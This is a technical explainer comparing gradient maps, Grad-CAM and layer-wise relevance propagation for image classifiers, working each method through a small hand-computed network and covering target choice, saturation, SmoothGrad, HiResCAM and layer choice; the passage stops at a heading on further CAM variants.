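# Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation compared: class conditioning, saturation, faithfulness and output format

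## What the three methods compute and what they are compared on

An attribution map assigns each part of a neural network's input a number that measures how much that part mattered for one chosen output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or larger patches, the output is normally the score of one class, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. People make these maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object it should recognise or on something that often appears with it in the training data.

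Gradient maps (2013), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) and Grad-CAM (2016) all work on an already trained network, starting from a class score and going backwards through the layers. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still groups them with the methods that need little computation, but notes that the user needs access to the network's internals and that the maps do not directly measure the causal effect of an image region on the output.

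### From pixels to class scores and back

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional layer, a filter (a small set of learned weights) slides over the grid. At each position, it multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is a feature map, a new grid of numbers, or activations, that shows where the image matches the filter's pattern and how strongly. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps, one per channel. Pooling layers shrink these grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the feature maps near the end of the network have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

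The last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit, which can be positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a user can learn little from a score of 3 without the scores of the other classes.

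During training, backpropagation runs through the network from output to input. It uses the chain rule to compute, layer by layer, how much the output would change if each value in that layer changed slightly. A ReLU lets this derivative through where its input was positive and blocks it where its input was negative. For an attribution map, the weights stay fixed, and the backward pass goes from the chosen class score to a layer of feature maps or all the way to the pixels. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM use the derivatives themselves, while LRP passes shares of the score back along the same route.

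### Sensitivity, location and shares of the score

A gradient map measures how sensitive the class score is to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for convolutional image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. A pixel with a large derivative needs to change very little to move the score a lot. Most people who ask why a network recognised a rooster want to know which pixels are evidence of a rooster, and sensitivity does not quite measure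 that. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses a photograph in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. The flower pixels can have a high sensitivity, because the right change to them would uncover more rooster and raise the score, although yellow flowers are no evidence of a rooster. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the question that sensitivity answers, "what makes this image more/less a car?", from the question "what makes this image a car?"

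Grad-CAM shows roughly where in the image the network found features that support the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between detecting high-level patterns, such as parts of objects, and preserving their position, which the later fully connected layers lose. The method weights each feature map by its averaged gradient, adds the weighted maps and drops negative values. It generalises class activation mapping, an earlier technique that required a particular design for the end of the network and often meant retraining. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and can start from any differentiable output, including a word in a generated caption.

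LRP divides the class score among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to explain the value of the score, and argued in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the derivative at an image has no direct relationship to that value. Their method assigns the whole score to the output unit as its "relevance". It then redistributes each unit's relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until all of it reaches the pixels. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which Montavon and colleagues compare to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a node also flows out. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints of this kind rather than by one algorithm. Several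 propagation rules satisfy the constraints, exactly or approximately, and they give different maps, so a description of an LRP map is incomplete unless it names the rule.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a linear classifier to illustrate the difference between sensitivity and shares. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 5 and a value of 0. Its sensitivity is high because changing its value would change the score, but it gets no share of the current score because it contributes 5 × 0 = 0.

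Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ without either being wrong. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that the question of which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on its own assumptions about what importance means. We can still compare methods on properties that matter to almost anyone who uses a map and that can be checked whatever the method's assumptions.

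### The four points of comparison

The comparison covers class conditioning, saturation, faithfulness and output format.

A map is class-conditioned if its computation starts from the score of one chosen class. All three methods meet this condition. For LRP, *What is relevant in a text document?* describes a separate redistribution for every possible target class, each with its own evidence for and against. A map is class-discriminative if, in addition, the maps for different classes separate the evidence for each. A class-conditioned map is not necessarily class-discriminative. The scores of "cat" and "dog" come from the same feature maps, and the two backward passes go through the same lower layers with the same weights, so the resulting maps may be nearly identical even though the passes start from different scores. Selvaraju and colleagues criticized the pixel-level gradient methods of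 their day for producing such similar maps.

The Grad-CAM paper defines "class-discriminative" more narrowly than this report does, requiring a map to localise the target category in the image. That works as long as the network recognises cats from the part of the image that shows the cat. If the network has learned to recognise them by the litter box, a "cat" map that highlights the litter box fails to localise the cat, even though it correctly separates the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

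Saturation occurs when a feature matters to the output but small changes in it don't change the output. Suppose a "tiger" score rises with the amount of striped texture up to a ceiling, and a photograph has far more stripes than it needs to reach that ceiling. Adding or removing a few stripes makes no difference, so the derivative is zero, but removing all of them would make the score collapse. A method that relies on the derivative at this photograph therefore assigns the stripes zero attribution. Under a formal requirement listed in the survey by Sarpong and Commey, a feature that changes the prediction must receive a non-zero attribution. Applying this requirement takes a baseline, which is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of the feature. The requirement is usually called "sensitivity", which is confusing because "sensitivity analysis" is an established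 name for computing the gradient, and the gradient can violate the requirement.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model computed. Selvaraju and colleagues described it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. Such wording is hard to test, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work either leaves the definition informal or substitutes a specific test. The paper's own definition requires that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a stated intervention on the input, and that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first requirement because they measure local sensitivity, while the changes people make are larger. Whether they fail depends on the intervention, however. The gradient of a smooth function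 predicts the effect of a small enough change almost perfectly, but it may not predict the effect of removing a whole object. A claim that a map is faithful should therefore specify the intervention.

Agreement with human judgement is separate from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) describes an explanation that highlights the cat in a picture when the model relied on the litter box. A viewer would approve of that map without learning that the model relied on the box. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations carry legal consequences.

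A mismatch between a map and human attention alone is also no reason to reject the map or the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes correct answers for which the map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court while human attention went to the players. The lines are good evidence of which sport is being played. For the same reason, a high score for overlap with hand-drawn outlines of objects does not establish faithfulness. The overlap depends both on whether the model used the object and on whether the map showed that use correctly, and the score does not separate the two.

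Output format means the resolution, sign and scale of a map's values. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues has one unsigned value per pixel, the largest magnitude among its colour channels. Grad-CAM produces a grid the size of the feature maps, 14 by 14 in the original paper's networks, with no negative values. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of such a grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is fine enough to locate a hand but too coarse to separate its fingers. LRP gives each input a signed value, and under a rule that conserves relevance these values add up to the class score. A user can then sum them over a pixel's colour channels or over a region and read the result as a share of the score.

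These differences also affect what a blank area of a heatmap means. In a gradient map, it means that small changes there would hardly move the score. In a Grad-CAM map, it can also mean that the weighted features were negative and the method dropped them. In an LRP map, it can also mean that positive and negative relevance cancelled out.

### A network to compute by hand

A very small network is enough to work through all three methods by hand. Its input has two positions, each with a red and a green value. Its one convolutional layer has two filters, each covering a single position at a time. Channel 1 responds where red exceeds green, and channel 2 responds to the sum of the two colours. Two class scores, a and b, are weighted sums of the four activations.

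| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 3 |
| Channel 1: ReLU(red − green) | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 2: ReLU(red + green) | 3 | 4 |
| Weight of channel 1 in score a | 2 | 0 |
| Weight of channel 2 in score a | 1 | −1 |
| Weight of channel 1 in score b | −1 | 0 |
| Weight of channel 2 in score b | 0 | 1 |

At position 2, red minus green is −2, so the ReLU sets channel 1 to zero there. The scores follow from the table:

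- Score a = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 1
- Score b = −1 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 3

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.12 for class a and 0.88 for class b, so the network predicts b, although a's score is also positive. It is still legitimate to compute an attribution map for class a. The map explains a's score of 1, but it cannot by itself explain why b scored higher.

Channel 1 at position 1 raises a and lowers b, while channel 2 at position 2 does the opposite. Channel 2 at position 1 raises a without affecting b. The network has no bias terms, the constants that real layers usually add to their sums, so both scores come entirely from the four input values. The example favors Grad-CAM in one respect, because the network's feature maps have as many positions as the input, whereas in a real classifier one feature-map cell covers many pixels.

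## Choosing the class score and computing its gradient

A backward pass can start from any of several measures of a network's support for a class: the logit, the probability, the logarithm of the probability, or the difference between two logits, which measures how far one class leads another. Users often leave this choice to the software. Wang and Wang point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that PyTorch classifiers usually end before the softmax, so popular attribution libraries explain the logit even with methods designed for the probability. Sarpong and Commey also explain the logit, but they ask authors to report the assumptions behind a map.

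### The gradient map of a logit

Computing a gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass:

1. Run the image through the trained network and keep the activations of every layer.
2. Set the derivative of the chosen logit to 1 and that of every other logit to 0.
3. Work back through the layers. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies the derivatives by its weights, this time from output to input. A ReLU that gave zero in the forward pass blocks the derivative. A max-pooling layer sends the derivative to the position that supplied the maximum and gives the others zero.
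4. At the pixels, take the magnitude of each derivative and keep the largest of the three colour channels.

In the small network, red at position 1 affects score a through channel 1, which has a weight of 2 in a, and channel 2, which has a weight of 1. Both ReLUs are active, so the derivative is 2 + 1 = 3. Green at position 1 enters channel 1 with a minus sign, so its derivative is −2 + 1 = −1. At position 2 only channel 2 is active, and its weight in a is −1, so both colours there get −1. The gradient of a with respect to red 1, green 1, red 2 and green 2 is therefore (3, −1, −1, −1). The same steps give (−1, 1, 1, 1) for b.

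Step 4 turns these into a map of (3, 1) for class a and (1, 1) for class b. The map for b gives both positions the same value, although position 2 supplies nearly all the evidence for b and position 1 counts against it. The map is still correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change to a colour value at either position changes the score for b by the same amount.

Real gradient maps usually carry some information about location. Simonyan and colleagues passed theirs to a colour-segmentation algorithm, drew boxes around the results and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without object locations.

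### What softmax does to the gradient

Starting from the target's probability instead of its logit adds the softmax layer to the backward pass. If the target has probability p and another class has probability q, the derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the target's logit and −p·q with respect to the other class's logit. The first derivative has two terms, p − p², because the target's logit appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax fraction, while the other class's logit appears only in the denominator. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) uses these two values as the starting relevance for a contrastive version of LRP.

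By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the target's logit, minus p·q times the gradient of each other logit. With two classes q equals 1 − p, so the two factors are the same size. In the small network p(b) is 0.881 and the factor is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. The gradient of p(b) is then 0.105 times the difference between the two logit gradients:

| Target for class b | Gradient over red 1, green 1, red 2, green 2 | Factor applied to the difference | Same factor if b led by 12 |
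|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of b | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | – | – |
| Logit of b minus logit of a | (−4, 2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of b | (−0.42, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.105 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Log-probability of b | (−0.48, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | 0.119 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last three rows show the same pattern at three scales. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two classes are equally likely, and it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. This is saturation at the output. When b leads by 12, its probability is so close to 1 that a small change to any pixel barely moves it. The same factor multiplies every entry of the gradient, so stretching the colour scale restores the heatmap. Stretching does not fix saturation inside the network, where single entries can vanish. If several images are shown on a common scale, the heatmaps for the most confident predictions will look blank.

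The log-probability's factor is 1 − p, which is 0.881 for class a. As a becomes less likely, this factor approaches 1, while the probability's factor approaches 0.

Rounding can distort the map more than the shrinking does. Once the lead reaches about 18, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The computed p(1 − p) is then zero while −p·q is not, so the target's gradient drops out of the map and only the rival's remains. A user can avoid this by starting from the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), computed directly from the logits as the target's logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. With two classes, this is the difference between the logits.

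### More than two classes

With many classes, the probability gradient compares the target with all its rivals at once. Wang and Wang show that it equals the target logit's gradient minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients, all multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the target's probability. A rival with probability q has weight q/(1 − p), its share of the probability not assigned to the target. The gradient of the log-odds is the same weighted contrast without the factor p(1 − p). Because the weights depend on the image, the pattern can differ from the gradient of any single difference between two logits.

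In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network that distinguishes 200 bird species gave an image a probability of 0.484 for groove-billed ani, 0.251 for fish crow and 0.182 for shiny cowbird. In a probability map for the ani, the crow therefore gets a weight of 0.49 and the cowbird 0.35, and the remaining 197 species share 0.16. Subtracting only the highest-scoring other class, which they call max contrast, ignores the cowbird. It also makes the maps for the ani and the crow exact negatives of each other, because each is subtracted from the other. The weighted map showed that the bird's head, which supported both the ani and the cowbird, supported the cowbird more.

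Another reason that giving all 199 rivals equal weight works badly is that most of them have nothing to do with the image, so subtracting the average of their maps changes very little. Wang and Wang found the resulting maps almost identical to those for the plain logit, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found the same when they repeated the comparison in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Both teams used Grad-CAM for these maps, but the weights are the same for any backward method.

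### The part of a logit that does not affect the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more basic objection to using the logit as a target. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so all the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything.

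Suppose we add ten times the green value at position 2 to both scores of the small network. The scores rise from 1 and 3 to 31 and 33, and the probability of b remains 0.881. The gradients become (3, −1, −1, 9) for a and (−1, 1, 1, 11) for b, so both magnitude maps now highlight position 2. The gradient of the difference is still (−4, 2, 2, 2). Two networks that agree on every prediction can therefore have completely different logit maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" as explanations of how the network distinguishes classes.

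They still have to explain why the logit gradients of ordinary trained networks often look sensible. They hypothesise that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If we read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images, its gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. The gradient would then look structured whenever this implicit model resembles the real data, whether or not the structure helps to separate the classes.

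To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some versions had an extra training term that brought the implicit model closer to the data or penalised large gradients, and one had a term that pushed the model away from the data. They replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the first group and most with maps from the version pushed away from the data. Maps from the first group even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. These results fit the hypothesis, but the last one also casts doubt on the test, since a map computed from another model can hardly describe the ordinary network's own computation.

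Training has fixed a given network's logits, so a logit map is not arbitrary for that network. The gradient correctly describes what would raise a logit, but part of what it describes may be common to all classes, and the map does not separate that part from the rest. The difference between two logits, the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds all avoid this problem, because adding the same term to every logit leaves them unchanged.

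Loss gradients can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave with a small amplitude and a high frequency to the loss. A wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the derivative for each pixel by as much as 10. They also note that the loss gradient of a confident prediction is close to zero, so a little noise left over from training could outweigh it.

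### Which target to use

The choice makes a measurable difference in ordinary networks. Wang and Wang tested nine convolutional networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, nudging every pixel slightly in the direction of its gradient's sign. Nudges based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than the alternatives, while changes in the logit tracked neither probability nor accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this pattern after finding that the original experiment had allowed changes of up to 0.003 per pixel, rather than the reported 0.001, and correcting an error in its update formula. The result is good evidence that the logit and the probability can change differently in practice, but weak evidence that one map explains better, because the gradient of any quantity is by definition the direction in which small changes raise it fastest.

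The target should therefore depend on the question. The difference between the logits of b and a suits the question of why the network chose b over a, and the log-odds of b suit the question of why it chose b over everything else. The single logit suits someone who wants to see what supports a class regardless of the other classes, for example to find both the cat and the dog in one picture. Wang and Wang judged that logit maps localise objects better, while probability maps bring out the contrast between classes. A two-class network with a single output doesn't require this choice, because its one logit already measures the lead of one class over the other.

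A common reason for preferring logits comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who noted that a class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall. This was a problem for them because they were generating artificial images that a network would score highly for a class, but someone using an attribution map may want to see this effect.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input extends the gradient map. After the backward pass, it multiplies each signed derivative by the input value at the same position, then sums the products over each pixel's colour channels. This treats the derivatives as the weights of a linear model, in which each input contributes its weight times its value to the score. Wang and Wang trace the method to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues.

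| Target | Red 1 | Green 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a | 6 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Score b | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| b minus a | −8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 | 8 | 2 |

The two positions of class b, which looked the same in the magnitude map, now get −1 and 4. Each row also adds up to its target: 1, 3 and the lead of 2. This is because a ReLU network without bias terms acts like a weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same ReLUs stay active. In a network with biases, the products generally don't add up to the target. The third row shows how much a contrast can change the reading, since position 1 seems to count only slightly against b until its support for a is included.

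Because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel value, a pixel with a value of zero gets zero attribution however much it matters. If black is encoded as 0, for example, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). Many networks receive images from which the training average has been subtracted, and in those images the pixels close to the average colour get little or no attribution. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that the product looks sharper partly because the photograph is sharp, since an edge in the image can show up in the map even if the gradient has no edge there.

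### Noise, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots. The network may rely on scattered pixels, which can't be ruled out by looking at the map. Or the derivative may change sharply between nearly identical images.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed how depth can make gradients noisy. In a newly initialised ReLU network, a typical input activates about half the units in each layer, and two different inputs both activate only about a quarter. A path through the network that is active for one input so has a one-in-two chance at each layer of being active for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients falls to 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In a 24-layer network, the gradient plotted against the input looked like white noise. Skip connections, which add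 a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with a standard normalisation of the activations. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It makes noise in a trained classifier plausible but doesn't show how much there is.

Smilkov and colleagues looked at a trained one. They moved gradually from one photograph to a version with so little added noise that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages:

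SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [gradient at (x + noise 1) + … + gradient at (x + noise n)]

Fluctuations that change sign from copy to copy largely cancel out. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes 50 forward and backward passes, while a plain gradient map needs one.

The SmoothGrad paper recommends much stronger noise than the invisible noise that made the derivatives swing, so the method does more than remove tiny fluctuations. It describes the network's average sensitivity over a neighbourhood of visibly noisy images, which may differ from its sensitivity at the original image. The paper's evidence comes from visual inspection of 200 images, for which the maps looked more coherent, and its explanation of why the method works is a conjecture.

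Later measurements are mixed. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, ranked 11 methods by their average place on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, SmoothGrad came first on eye scans and tied with the plain gradient on microscope images, while the plain gradient came first on ultrasound. For ViT-Base, a transformer, SmoothGrad came last overall. Averaging is therefore worth trying on a noisy map, but a smoother map is not evidence of a better one.

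Guided backpropagation produces clean pictures by changing the backward pass. It blocks every negative derivative that reaches a ReLU from the layer above, as well as the derivatives that an inactive ReLU already blocks. In the small network, the derivative of class a's score with respect to channel 2 at position 2 is −1. The rule sets it to zero, so the result is (3, −1, 0, 0) instead of the true gradient, (3, −1, −1, −1). For class b, the result is (0, 0, 1, 1), which omits the evidence against b at position 1.

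The output of guided backpropagation is generally not the derivative of any class score, so a user cannot read it as sensitivity. Smilkov and colleagues found that its maps were the sharpest of those they compared but tended to fail on images with a uniform background.

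## Computing a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a layer of feature maps, so its derivatives pass through fewer layers than a gradient map's and are less likely to become noisy.

### The steps

1. Choose a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Run the image through the network and keep that layer's feature maps, after their ReLU. Call the activation of channel k at position i A_k(i), and the number of positions Z.
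2. Run the backward pass from the chosen logit y, as for a gradient map, but only as far as the chosen layer. This gives one derivative, ∂y/∂A_k(i), for every activation.
3. Average each channel's derivatives over all positions to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i ∂y/∂A_k(i).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results at each position: Σ_k α_k × A_k(i).
5. Replace negative sums with zero.
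6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale its values for display.

A channel's weight measures how strongly its feature affects the class score over the whole image, and its feature map shows where that feature appears. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map.

### Why Grad-CAM averages the derivatives

The averaging comes from class activation mapping (CAM), the earlier technique that Grad-CAM generalises. CAM requires a network that ends with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by one linear layer. If w_k is the linear layer's weight for channel k and the chosen class, the score is

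y = Σ_k w_k × [(1/Z) × Σ_i A_k(i)] + bias

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so we can also add up the channels at each position first:

y = (1/Z) × Σ_i [Σ_k w_k × A_k(i)] + bias

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the CAM map. Its average plus the bias equals the score exactly.

In such a network, the derivative of y with respect to A_k(i) is w_k/Z at every position, so the average, α_k, is also w_k/Z. The weighted sum in step 4 is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling for display removes that constant. Selvaraju and colleagues used this derivation to show that Grad-CAM includes CAM as a special case. In networks that end differently, the derivatives within a channel can vary by position, and Grad-CAM still averages them.

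### What the averaging loses

The small network has no pooling layer, and its two scores weight each position separately. The derivatives in step 2 are simply those weights.

| | Derivatives for channel 1 | Derivatives for channel 2 | Channel weights | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Class b | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 2) |

For class b, position 1 gets −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1 and position 2 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. Position 1 therefore looks like evidence for b, half as strong as position 2. But setting the red and green values at position 1 to zero raises the score for b from 3 to 4, so position 1 was evidence against b.

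Most of the error comes from channel 2. Score b depends on this channel only at position 2, where the derivative is 1. Grad-CAM applies the average of 0.5 at both positions, so position 1 gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for an activation that has no effect on b. Averaging also halves the negative derivative of channel 1, which reduces the evidence against b from −1 to −0.5. The total at position 1 is therefore 1 instead of −1.

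The map for class a has a different fault. Channel 2 raises a at position 1 and lowers it at position 2, so its two derivatives cancel and the channel contributes nothing to the map. The map is zero at position 2, although that position lowers the score by 4. Adding up the values would not reveal either error, because the maps sum by coincidence to the correct class scores, 1 and 3.

### HiResCAM

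Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the averaging step and removed it. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and only then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM(i) = Σ_k [∂y/∂A_k(i)] × A_k(i)

For class a, this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 at position 1 and −1 × 4 = −4 at position 2. For class b, it gives −1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = −1 and 1 × 4 = 4. The maps before any ReLU are (5, −4) and (−1, 4), and deleting a position lowers the score by that position's value. Gradient × input gave the same position totals. HiResCAM applies the gradient × input calculation to feature maps, and the two methods agree here because the small network has no biases and each filter covers a single position.

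Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the map comes from the last convolutional layer and that layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and its derivatives with respect to the activations are the weights. The HiResCAM value at a position is therefore the sum of the terms that the position adds to the score. With more layers after the convolutional layer, the score is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so the proof doesn't apply.

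| What follows the last convolutional layer | Does the guarantee hold? | Does HiResCAM equal Grad-CAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Yes | Yes, after rescaling |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Yes | Generally not |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No | Generally not |
| Global max pooling and one linear layer | Not directly | Generally not |

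Both methods therefore give the same map for a standard ResNet at its last layer. The last row of the table describes a prostate-cancer classifier that Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain in *Beyond Occlusion*. Its max pooling passes each channel's derivative only to the position of the maximum. A second cancerous region with almost the same activation would get a derivative of zero from that channel, although it would become the maximum if the first were removed.

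The averaging error also occurs in large trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet, fixing at zero all the weights from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps to the rest of the network. As a result, nothing in the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, could affect a class score. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 100 composite images, each with one animal at the top and another of the same class in the bottom strip. They measured the size of a map as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The part of the map in the bottom strip averaged 22.7% of the size of the whole map for Grad-CAM and 0.0% for HiResCAM.

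They also prove that an untrained network with a similar restriction gets positive Grad-CAM values in the unseen area on average. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random weights the sum in step 4 is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU keeps only the positive values.

In the same experiment, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although pixels in the upper part of that area did influence the score. Each convolution spreads information to neighbouring positions, so a cell in the last feature map depends on pixels well beyond the patch of image it is drawn over. The guarantee therefore applies to feature-map cells, and a blank patch in the enlarged map does not prove that the network ignored the pixels beneath it.

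Viewers may still prefer the less accurate Grad-CAM map. Draelos and Carin showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, each pair explaining the same prediction by a ResNet variant without global average pooling. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM may therefore help someone who wants to outline objects, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the network used. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

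### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps located objects less and less well at earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. In the earlier, higher-resolution stages, the map no longer located the cat or the dog in their test image. These findings come from looking at example maps.

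The averaging is probably the reason. An early filter might respond to vertical edges, which occur on the cat, the dog and the furniture. An edge can support "cat" in one place and have no effect on it in another, but Grad-CAM gives the filter the same weight everywhere. A late filter that responds to cat ears is more likely to have a similar effect wherever it is active.

A Grad-CAM map equals CAM only if it uses the feature maps that feed the global pooling layer. In a ResNet, these are the output of the last block, after its skip connection. In VGG-16, the final pooling layer reduces the maps from 14 by 14 cells to 7 by 7.

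### The final ReLU and counterfactual maps

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU in step 5 because they wanted only the features that raise the class score, and expected negative cells to belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, their error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This result is a good reason to use the ReLU for drawing boxes around objects, but a weaker reason to use it for explaining predictions. The error was even lower, at 58.19%, when they replaced every derivative with its absolute value, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. They pointed out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so confusing classes adds little to the error.

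In the small network, the ReLU changes the HiResCAM map for b from (−1, 4) to (0, 4), which makes position 1 look irrelevant. Keeping the negative values was useful to Krebs and colleagues, who used plain CAM, which has no final ReLU. A pathologist who reviewed their maps of 87 tissue samples found that the maps also correctly picked out patterns of non-cancerous tissue.

Applying the ReLU before subtracting one class's map from another's also distorts the comparison. Subtracting the signed HiResCAM map for a from the one for b gives (−6, 8), which sums to b's lead of 2. Subtracting after the ReLU gives (−5, 4), which sums to −1. It is safer to save the signed map and apply the ReLU only for display, or to start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits.

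Selvaraju and colleagues proposed "counterfactual explanations" to find evidence against a class. They negate every derivative before averaging, which negates the whole weighted sum. The ReLU then keeps the values that were originally negative, so the map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. But the averaging error remains: class b's weighted sum of (1, 2) becomes (−1, −2), so the counterfactual map is blank, although removing position 1 would raise the score. Negating the HiResCAM map gives (1, −4), and the ReLU leaves (1, 0), which correctly identifies position 1.

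### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

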